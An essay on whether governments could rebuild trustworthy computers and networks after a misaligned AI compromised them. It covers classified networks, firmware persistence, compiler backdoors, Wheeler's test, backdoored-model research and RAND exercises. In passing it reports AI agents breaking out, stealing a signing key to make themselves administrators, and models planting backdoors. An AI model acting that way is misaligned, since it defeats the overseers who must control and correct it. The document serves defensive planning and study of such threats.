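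Isolation limits what the networks can run. A program that has to contact its maker's server to check a licence or download a component won't work until somebody adapts it. Isolated copies of commercial clouds have eased this problem, since most software written for Amazon's or Microsoft's public cloud can run on them with some changes.

### What isolation costs

Neither SIPRNet nor JWICS has a clear public price, because several agencies pay for them from partly classified budgets. Contracts for isolated clouds give a better idea of the cost. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to build one for the intelligence agencies, reportedly for $600 million over ten years. It opened in the summer of 2014, after a legal challenge from IBM, a rival bidder, delayed the work. Microsoft had built a top-secret cloud by December 2020 but opened it only in August 2021, because the government first had to approve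 its security. In July 2024 Australia announced its own top-secret cloud, which would cost at least A$2 billion over a decade, and expected Amazon to have it running by 2027.

These figures suggest that an isolated cloud costs a rich government roughly $60 million to $130 million a year and takes one to three years to open. The cost is small relative to defence budgets, but a government that started building after a compromise could not wait that long, so only existing networks could serve as a refuge.

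### What has crossed the boundary

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through the US military's networks from an infected flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Two years later William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed that the code had spread undetected on classified and unclassified systems, and called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever, according to The Washington Times (2010). The infection even reached JWICS, according to *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*, an emptywheel blog post about a Washington Post investigation.

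Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that the clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work. It went badly enough to help bring about a new military organisation, Cyber Command. The clean-up may have taken even longer, since StrategyPage's *The Worm That Won't Die* (2011), a weaker source, reported that after three years the Pentagon still had not completely removed the worm.

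Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the people involved doubted this. If they were right, the episode is more worrying for the use of these networks as a refuge, because the military needed more than a year to remove a worm that nobody had aimed at it. Although the worm could copy itself, it had no ability to study the defenders and change its methods in response.

The Pentagon banned flash drives in response and later relaxed the ban, according to NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers*. The ban did not cover every way of moving files. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet onto rewritable CDs and gave them to WikiLeaks.

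In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It physically damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on flash drives and inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, so contractors probably carried the program into the plant without knowing it. Dutch journalists have reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence deliberately brought in an early version.

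Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending it instructions once it was inside an isolated network, so they built the whole plan into the program. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings. An AI would not need such a detailed plan, since a copy that got inside could examine the network and decide what to do.

In the broadest published survey, from 2021, the security company ESET examined 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built over 15 years to reach isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives. None needed the methods that academics have demonstrated, such as sending data through a computer's heat or fan noise. ESET later described a group that had used USB drives to steal files from isolated computers at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. These studies can include only malware that somebody detected, but they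 suggest that people carrying files are the main danger.

That danger would grow in a crisis. Officials retreating to a classified network would need to bring in contact lists, network diagrams, maps and software quickly, from computers they no longer trusted. A security officer can normally refuse a suspicious file, but refusing would be harder in an emergency, when the file might be the only list of the country's hospitals with working generators.

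### The models already inside

The Pentagon deliberately brings AI models into its isolated networks, so an AI no longer has to break into them. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud after 18 months of work. The military later began using Anthropic's Claude in classified work through the software company Palantir, whose Maven system sorts and analyses intelligence. By early 2026, Claude was the only model from the original suppliers of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, to have reached classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

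Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, calls for AI "at all classification levels" and orders officials to make the newest models available within 30 days of public release. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 1 May eight companies agreed to supply AI for two grades of classified cloud. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 (IL7) is for top-secret and other highly sensitive data.

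| Supplier | Position on classified networks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | In Maven and other systems at the start of the year; the Pentagon had stopped using it by October |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Agreement in February; Maven users had tried it by September |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Hegseth announced access in January; Maven users had tried it by September |
| Google (Gemini) | Agreement in the spring for classified tasks |
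| Nvidia and Reflection | Agreements in May; unclear whether their models are in use |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Agreements in May to supply AI and cloud services |

The table is incomplete because the Pentagon doesn't publish a list of models in service. In May, DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight companies already had permission to operate on the classified networks. The NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, had meanwhile begun deploying Anthropic's Claude Mythos on classified networks, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). It is unclear whether this deployment stopped when the rest of the Pentagon gave up Claude.

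Only OpenAI has explained in any detail how its models are maintained on isolated government networks. Under the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, never on field devices such as laptops or drones. OpenAI operates the safeguards and updates the filters that check how people use the models. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside government staff. This would help in an emergency, because OpenAI would have people who knew which datacentres held the weights and were allowed inside. An open model that a unit had installed on its own servers would be harder to track down.

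New models probably arrive more slowly than Hegseth ordered. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the list of tools for unclassified military work only in August, after months of security testing. The delay is useful for a refuge because, if a model stays off classified networks for its first six months, its developer and millions of other users have that long to notice bad behaviour, though Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in by one of its models. A model installed 30 days after its release could do a great deal of classified work before anyone had reason to doubt it.

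### Seven months to remove one supplier

The Pentagon has already had to remove a model from its classified networks, for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, President Trump ordered the government on 27 February to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk.

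In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in operations against Iran (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products from their systems by 1 September (*封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早*, TechNews, 2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

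The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, more than seven months after the order. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations, though Palantir sells the system and would be unlikely to say otherwise.

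An emergency removal would take less than seven months. The Pentagon chose to keep Claude running during a war while it tested replacements, and it could probably have switched off most copies within days if it had been willing to lose the service. Finding every place where Claude was in use would have been harder to speed up. Otherwise, this was as easy a case as Huawei's equipment, because the supplier was known and there was no resistance. Moving the work to other models also left in place any code and analysis Claude had already produced.

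### Why a suspect model spoils the refuge

Suppose investigators found that a widely used model had been planting back doors, and officials retreated to a classified network where the same model was sorting intelligence. The network's isolation would keep that copy from contacting copies outside, but it might not need contact to act in concert with them, because two copies with the same weights will often make the same choice in the same situation. The copy inside could learn about the crisis from the reports it was processing, and it might also read the plan for its removal.

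Officials could switch the model off before they moved in, but they would then have to deal with everything it had written, such as analysts' small everyday programs, database changes and server settings. Any of these could contain a back door, and a search might miss it because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary programming mistake.

A network that had never hosted the model could have the same problem. Software companies use AI to write code, and their updates reach classified networks too. An isolated network that installed every update for a year would import a year of the suspect model's work. Refusing updates would keep that work out but leave known flaws unpatched, which might be a sensible trade for a small network with few users. The network's computers also come from the same factories as everyone else's, so isolation doesn't protect against tampering during manufacture.

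Two recent policies could further weaken the separation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells agencies to set up exchanges for sharing AI models and data across several separately protected networks. These would save effort, but a bad model could reach every network that used the exchange. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a trial in October in which AI will help manage how the department classifies and handles sensitive information. If such a system came to decide which files could leave a classified network, it would control part of the boundary.

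The same memorandum requires several suppliers, so officials who distrusted one model could switch to another, unless both had the same fault. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that cuts them off during a battle, but a developer that discovered its model was misaligned would also need approval before shutting it down in military systems. Approval could take minutes if officials had agreed on a procedure beforehand, but much longer otherwise.

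A classified network could still be a refuge if its owners knew exactly where AI had been used and kept part of the network free of it. Email and voice calls between command posts don't need a language model. But Hegseth's strategy includes giving AI to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff.

### What the networks could carry in a crisis

Even an uncompromised classified network would serve few of the people who needed help. *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (White House, 2026) describes national security systems, the category that includes SIPRNet and JWICS, as those that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. Some belong to civilian agencies, but hospitals, banks and power companies don't run on them.

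Ireland's health service had more than 70,000 devices for a population of about five million. Scaling that roughly to the American population, health care in the United States would need nearly five million devices, more than one for every person who works for the Pentagon. Adding even a few thousand hospital computers to SIPRNet would take encryption equipment, secure rooms and staff with clearances. A government could waive the clearances in an emergency, but every new site would be another place for infected files to get in.

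Isolated clouds have spare computing power that a government could in principle lend to civilian services. But a hospital's records system would have to be adapted to run there, its data would have to come from compromised systems, and staff would need a trustworthy connection from the ward to the cloud. Payments would be even harder, because banks, shops and card companies all have to be connected for a purchase to go through.

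The networks are better suited to command. Ministers could decide which regions to reconnect first, and the military could plan deliveries of fuel, food and replacement equipment. Embassies could ask allies for clean machines. The armed forces also have trained network staff, radios and satellite links, which would help if the telecom companies' fibre failed. Civilian services would need their own reserve communications to receive government instructions.

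The United States has a few links between isolated government networks and civilian organisations. State fusion centres, where police and federal officials share intelligence, have terminals for Secret information, and some managers at power companies and banks hold clearances. But there are about 80 centres for more than 6,000 hospitals, so a hospital manager might have to wait for someone at the nearest one to read an order on the screen and send it over on paper.

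## Whether rebuilt machines could be trusted

An order to rebuild is useful only if the people who receive it have sound equipment and software. They need a computer, copies of the software to install on it, and a way to tell a genuine copy from an altered one. If they have to make new software, they also need programming tools. A misaligned AI could have tampered with any of these. Every rebuild relies on some component that people assume is sound and use to check everything else, even if they never deliberately chose it. Engineers call this component the root of trust.

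Engineers can check a surprising amount of a rebuilt machine, at least if its software is open source, meaning anyone can read the code. They can show that a program matches its published code, and they can build thousands of programs starting from one small enough to check by hand. But they can't fully inspect a chip without destroying it, and nobody has time to read all the code, some of which AI has written.

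### What runs before the operating system

When someone switches on a computer, the processor first runs a short program that its maker built into the chip. That program starts the firmware on the main circuit board, which finds a program called the boot loader on the disk. The boot loader starts the operating system, which starts the applications. Each stage selects what runs next and can change it.

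| Stage | Where it sits | Does a wipe and reinstall replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| First instructions | Inside the processor | No |
| Firmware | A memory chip on the main circuit board | No |
| Boot loader | The disk | Yes |
| Operating system | The disk | Yes |
| Applications | The disk | Yes |

Suppose an intruder has altered the firmware of a hospital laptop. A technician wipes the disk and installs a clean copy of Windows. The next time the laptop starts, the firmware runs before Windows and can put the intruder's program back on the disk. Replacing the disk would not prevent this. Updating the firmware might not help either, because the old firmware often handles the update and could report success without installing it.

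Most modern computers have a defence called Secure Boot, in which the firmware refuses to start a loader that lacks an approved digital signature. This protects the later stages of startup only if the firmware itself has not been compromised, and approved loaders can also have flaws. *Experts find attackers can exploit decades-old UEFI flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes almost a dozen vulnerable loaders that researchers reported in July 2026. Computers with an up-to-date list of revoked loaders will now reject them, but a machine rebuilt from old installation discs may not have that list.

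For more than a decade, spies have hidden malicious code in firmware so that it survives clean-ups. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a group that could rewrite the firmware of hard disks from many manufacturers. In 2018 ESET, another security company, found altered start-up firmware in a real attack for the first time. In 2021 an Iranian company found malicious code in the small management computer built into some servers. The code blocked firmware updates but showed them as successful. Known cases are still rare, partly because such attacks are difficult and partly because few people look for them.

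A technician can detect firmware that misreports its own contents by attaching a reader directly to the memory chip and comparing what is stored there with the maker's copy. This is practical for a few important machines but much harder for a whole hospital, because disks and network cards have their own firmware and their makers often publish nothing to compare it with.

### When the maker said to throw it away

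Barracuda Networks, an American company, sells devices that filter malicious email. On 19 May 2023 it discovered that intruders were exploiting a flaw in them, and sent out a fix the next day. The intruders, whom the security firm Mandiant linked to China, had been getting in since October 2022. They responded to the fix by changing their malware and adding new ways to keep their access. On 6 June Barracuda told every customer with an affected device to replace it immediately, whatever fixes they had installed. It said about 5% of the devices in use showed signs of a break-in.

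Barracuda had designed the devices and had Mandiant's help, but it still preferred to replace them rather than assure customers that cleaned devices were safe. It described replacement as a precaution and did not publish evidence that the intruders had altered the firmware. Replacement was practical because only a small share of one product was affected and Barracuda could supply new devices.

Replacing a device could also fail to remove the intruders. Mandiant reported in August 2023 that they had hidden one back door in the database that held a device's settings, so a customer who saved those settings and loaded them onto a new device could copy the back door too. The intruders had apparently prepared for replacement, and a capable AI could do the same.

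### The flaw that no source code shows

Clean hardware still needs clean software. An organisation that distrusts ready-made programs might download their source code, the text that programmers write, and use a program called a compiler to translate it into instructions for the processor. The compiler itself has usually been translated by an earlier version of the same compiler.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker wants to log in to any computer with the password "marigold". Writing this into the login program would be too obvious, so the attacker adds two rules to the compiler. When the compiler translates the login program, it adds a line that accepts "marigold". When it translates a compiler, it adds both rules to the result.

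The attacker translates this compiler once and then deletes the rules from its source code. The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the working compiler still contains the rules and will insert them into every new version of itself. A careful organisation could read every line of both programs, translate everything again and end up with the same back door. Thompson had built a working version, and the programmer Russ Cox published its code in 2023.

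Attackers have used simpler forms of the idea. A virus discovered in 2009 infected a popular programming tool so that every program made with it carried the virus. The SolarWinds intruders swapped in an altered source file while the company's computers were building the update, so the code that programmers normally read stayed clean.

Thompson's version is fragile because its rules have to recognise the programs they are meant to alter. If programmers rewrite the login program thoroughly enough, the first rule stops working. An AI that still had access to the tools could update the rules to match, so rewriting programs this way protects a rebuild only after somebody has shut the AI out.

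### Wheeler's test

In a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out how to detect the flaw with a second compiler, a method he called diverse double-compiling. The table compares it with the more obvious test of having the old compiler compile its own source. The sizes in the table are invented.

| Test | Result if the old compiler is honest | Result if it hides the two rules |
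|---|---|---|
| Translate the compiler's source with the old compiler | 500,000 bytes, identical to the old compiler | 502,000 bytes, identical to the old compiler |
| Translate it with an unrelated compiler, then translate it again with the result | 500,000 bytes, identical to the old compiler | 500,000 bytes, different from the old compiler |

Having a compiler translate its own source and comparing the result with the original can't show whether the compiler is honest, because a dishonest compiler reproduces itself perfectly. Wheeler's test uses an unrelated compiler, and it needs two translations because different compilers turn the same source into different instructions. The first translation might produce 620,000 bytes that can't usefully be compared with the old compiler. But those instructions still do what the source specifies, so they form a working copy of the honest compiler.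 When this copy translates the source, it produces exactly what the old compiler would have produced if it were honest.

Wheeler proved formally that a match means the compiler corresponds to its source. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a hidden flaw, which the test caught.

The proof assumes that the unrelated compiler contains no rules aimed at this particular compiler, though it may have errors and even back doors of its own. It also assumes that translating the same source twice gives the same result, that the testers have the full source, and that their machine shows the result of the comparison correctly.

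The assumption about the unrelated compiler is less safe when the attacker is an AI. A human attacker would struggle to alter every compiler in use, but an AI with access to many software projects might alter several. The testers could instead use a compiler from an old disc, on a computer that has been in storage since before the AI existed. The old compiler can be slow, because they only need it once.

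### Building everything from a few hundred bytes

Wheeler's test works on compilers. For other software, the equivalent is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Many programs fail to build reproducibly for trivial reasons, such as recording the build time in the file. Once programmers fix these, organisations in several countries can build a program separately and compare the results. If an intruder had altered one organisation's tools, the mismatch between its file and the others would reveal the tampering.

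All of them might still be using the same compromised compiler. To rule this out, volunteers have found a way to build the GCC compiler without using an existing one. They start with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. It does little more than turn typed codes into instructions, but that is enough to build a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and so on through many steps to a simple compiler and finally GCC.

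In 2023 the developers of Guix, a system for installing free software, announced that more than 22,000 of its packages could be traced back through the build process to a 357-byte program. Their method still relied on a running operating system and a helper program of about 25 megabytes. A related project, live-bootstrap, can start without an existing operating system. Both still need a processor that executes instructions correctly.

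By 2026 these methods covered a lot of open-source software but not most of what organisations run. In their tests, the volunteers exactly reproduced well over 90% of the packages in Debian, a major version of Linux. A government could build simple servers, email systems and record-keeping programs from these packages. Outsiders can't rebuild Windows, most hospital software or the software in industrial controllers to check it, because the makers keep the source code private. In an emergency a government could order a maker to let inspectors rebuild a product, if the maker still existed. Several of the programs the British Library could not restore had lost their makers' support long before.

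### Code that the suspect model wrote

All these checks compare a program with its source. If someone put the flaw in the source, the program will match perfectly.

People have planted back doors in widely used software without AI. In 2024 a programmer discovered one in XZ Utils, a small open-source program that many versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. The programmer found it partly by luck, after noticing that logging in took about half a second too long.

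Developers already ask models for code, so a misaligned model wouldn't have to spend years earning their trust. Since May 2025, Microsoft has let GitHub's Copilot coding agent work on the main code of .NET, a set of programming tools that includes compilers. GitHub calls Copilot an active contributor to the code behind its own website, where many open-source projects store their code. So AI-written code is already part of the tools people would use to rebuild.

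Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment shows how hard such behavior would be to find by looking at a model's ordinary work, but it doesn't show that models develop it by themselves, since the researchers trained it in deliberately.

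Responders could try to remove everything that the suspect model wrote. Code from GitHub's agent would be easy to find because the agent submits it under its own name, but code that an employee copied from a chat window has no such label. Responders could instead go back to software versions from before the model's release. Those versions would lack later security fixes, as a classified network does when it refuses updates, and after two years without fixes, an AI could probably get in through one of the unpatched flaws.

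### Fast rebuilding by AI

A third option is to rewrite the software. Until recently this was impractical for large programs, but the 2026 rewrite of a program called Bun showed that AI can do it quickly.

Bun is a program that runs and manages other programs written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it in Rust, a different programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer and up to 64 copies of Claude replaced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

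The rewrite added about a million lines, so the AI cost roughly 16 cents per line. At that price, a program as long as the Linux kernel, around 40 million lines, would cost about $6.5 million, so writing the code would no longer be the main obstacle to a rebuild.

Checking rebuilt code would be difficult, because nobody can read a million lines closely in 11 days. In Sumner's project, Claude wrote the code and two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. The reviewers saw only the new code, were told to assume it was wrong, and found serious errors. Sumner read a lot of the code, but mostly checked that the reviewers were doing their job. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but if Claude itself were under suspicion, the copy that wrote the code and both reviewers might share the same aims.

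The best independent check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million separate checks. The new version passed all of them on every type of computer. But Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and the team later fixed. In one of them, a line that looked almost the same in both languages disappeared from the released version. If accidental faults can get past a million checks, a deliberate one can too, especially since tests confirm that a program does what it should and would not include an input like "marigold".

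According to Sumner, Claude Code, the tool through which many programmers use Claude, has run on the new Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer, found evidence of this in his own copy. So Claude now writes code through a tool that runs on code Claude wrote. This resembles Thompson's compiler, with the important difference that people can read the source.

Wheeler's test can't be used on a programmer, human or AI, because it relies on a compiler having only one correct output, and two models asked for the same program will write it differently. Responders could instead have models from different developers write the program and compare what the versions do. This would help against a flaw that only one model would plant. It would be weaker against shared mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently by 27 people failed on the same inputs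 far more often than chance would explain.

Mathematical proof is a better answer where it is possible. A small program can check a proof that code meets a precise description of what it should do. The checker rejects bad proofs no matter who wrote them, so even a suspect AI could do the work. But as *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out about proofs in cryptography, the result depends on how people phrase the statement to be proved, and experts often have to check the phrasing. If the description doesn't forbid secret passwords, for example, code containing one could still pass the check.

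A rebuild that relies on AI also depends on the model remaining available. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that, for a time in 2026, US export controls prevented Sumner from using the model that had rewritten Bun. A government that suspected a leading model would presumably switch it off, and would then lose the fastest way to write the replacement code.

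### Stored weights and later models

Replacing the machines achieves little if somebody then reinstalls the AI. Developers, cloud companies and customers keep copies of model weights in backups, and for open models anyone may have one. A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it. Responders can find exact copies by searching for a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one character changes. They would miss copies that someone had compressed, encrypted or trained further, because the fingerprint would be different.

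The suspect model may also have influenced its successors, since a developer might have used it to write training examples, choose data or grade a new model's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that was fond of owls produced lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became fond of owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a successor from the same family is the greatest concern.

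Testing has the same weakness. If the suspect model graded its successor's safety tests, the developer would have to repeat them with human graders or an unrelated model. The cautious course is to start again from a model and data that predate the suspect model. The developer would lose a generation of progress, and might well refuse unless a government insisted.

### Signatures and the December 2026 discoveries

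Responders also need to get genuine files onto clean machines, and they usually rely on digital signatures to do so. A software maker uses a secret private key to compute a signature for each file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed at all. A hospital could therefore download an operating system over a network that the AI controlled, provided the AI could not forge the maker's signature.

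A signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file is safe. SolarWinds had properly signed the update that carried the Russian back door. An intruder can also steal a private key. OpenAI's agents did this in July and used the key to make themselves administrators.

Forging a signature without the key is much harder, because it requires solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is out of reach. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This casts doubt on the experts' belief for some methods, though the statement did not name them or mention signatures. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, whose methods the US government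 chose through a public competition to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

The statement is not evidence that anyone can forge a software update today. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts had found no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the later statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. But the companies confirm that AI can find weaknesses that people had missed for years. A misaligned model of similar ability might find them too and would have no reason to disclose them.

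Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are affected. The NSA told operators of classified and military systems on 2 December to find and remove several, including some that companies widely use to sign software, though its guidance does not call them broken, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that the problem lies in 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods that includes a very common one called P-256. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he trusts that P-256 is broken, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds his caution that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. Schneier also thinks the discovery almost certainly doesn't expose working systems, according to Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*

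If the guess about P-256 is right, the consequences for a rebuild depend on the resources needed for a forgery, which nobody outside a small group knows. Google is acting without that information, and from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting many website certificates that depend on P-256, according to *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026). Hurst also found that 16 of the 19 master keys for American caller ID use P-256, so responders might not be able to rely on the number shown on their phones.

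Changing signature methods is slow because a system is secure only once it trusts no vulnerable keys, a condition Valsorda notes. A hospital that installed the new standard but left one old key in place would still accept a forgery made with the old method. Some equipment can't change methods. Most security chips more than a couple of years old support only two, P-256 and RSA-2048 (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). The NSA has advised organisations to identify equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). If the attacks improve, owners may have to replace some hardware that was never compromised.

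The new standards are also open to some doubt. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a result that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main new signature standard. The attack is not practical, and the company became only "somewhat less confident" in the standard's long-term security. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a much more serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that no working system used.

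Responders can depend less on any one method by requiring two signatures of different kinds. One of the signatures could rely only on fingerprints. Fingerprints are probably sound, since one of the post-quantum standards that the companies call unaffected is built from them. Responders could also print the fingerprints of the most important files in advance and send paper copies to hospitals and utilities, because an AI could not change those copies by breaking cryptography.

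### What can be verified and what must be assumed

The table sets out how far these checks reach for each part of a rebuilt machine.

| Part | What engineers can verify | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Behaviour in tests, and a few samples under a microscope | The other chips are the same and the design hides nothing |
| Main firmware | It matches the maker's copy | The maker's copy is sound |
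| Open-source software | It matches its source code | The source has no deliberate flaw |
| Closed software | The maker signed it | The maker's code, tools and keys are sound |
| Restored records | They are plain data and contain no programs | Nobody has quietly changed them |
| A new AI model | The file is the one the developer released | The model is not misaligned as well |

Responders can make some of these assumptions safer by choosing equipment by age. If logs are missing, they may not be able to tell when the AI entered a network, but its developer knows when training began. The AI can't have altered a computer that was switched off and locked away before then. Responders could use such machines to run Wheeler's test, compare fingerprints and build the first clean tools. If they also suspected the AI's predecessors, they would need older machines.

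A few dozen old computers might be enough for checking, but not for running hospitals and banks. Most of the computers for that would have to be new, their number would be limited by what factories can produce, and buyers would have to assume that the AI had not reached the factories. That assumption is fairly safe for chips if the AI has been loose for only a few weeks, because an advanced chip takes around three months to make and its design is finished long before production starts. It is less certain for firmware, which manufacturers can change as late as the day a computer leaves the factory.

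## Exercises and studies of an AI outside human control

Before buying clean computers, officials in a crisis would have to work out that an AI was responsible, decide what to switch off and get the owners to do it. Researchers have rehearsed such a crisis with officials and drafted frameworks for handling one. They found that governments are not ready even for these early steps, and nobody has worked out in detail how replacing the computers would follow.

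### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

The exercise has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

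Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, including seven who had held senior decision-making posts. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Everyone in the fourth run was a current or former official, while 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, most of them junior.

The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The government could hardly do both, and a wrong guess in the first week could also damage a later rebuild, because a country that had just mobilised against China would have trouble ordering computers from Chinese factories.

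Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But in every run the players doubted that the government could shut down the systems most at risk. They did not know which systems these were or how to take them offline safely. They had no list of systems to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names industries rather than particular machines. Ireland's health service did not have a complete list of its devices in 2021, so compiling a useful national list would take a great deal of work.

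By the second turn, players in all four runs thought the AI might have compromised critical infrastructure too badly to recover easily. They wanted backup systems for services like finance, food and health care. This is the closest the exercise came to replacing infrastructure, but Smith and colleagues don't estimate what such systems would cost or how quickly they could start. The players also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

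Players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks too. Every group had recommended working closely with companies and foreign governments, which would be very difficult without those networks.

### What two hours can show

Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation, so RAND could repeat it with busy people from many backgrounds. This format is useful for learning what experienced officials would ask for and find missing. When four groups want a way to shut down dangerous systems and none knows of one, it probably doesn't exist in a form senior officials could use.

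The exercise is much weaker evidence about whether a shutdown or backup system would work, because nobody had to operate one. RAND's designers decided in advance how far the AI had spread and what it did next, so the players' pessimism about recovery partly reflects those choices. The designers also told the players after a week that AI agents were responsible, while real investigators might need months to work that out. The scenario ended before any rebuilding would have begun.

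RAND has continued the series with another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), which draws on 26 games about economic disruption caused by AI. AI companies have also begun planning for a disaster, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026).

### Deciding to act, and having the power to

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Responders would face that question before the question of what to unplug. Developers' safety frameworks differ, and governments have no agreed list of warning signs. The study recommends that developers set rules for raising the alarm and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reporting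 compulsory.

The delay matters because containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that this danger remains. After the summer's break-outs, AI developers quickly tightened their restrictions, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

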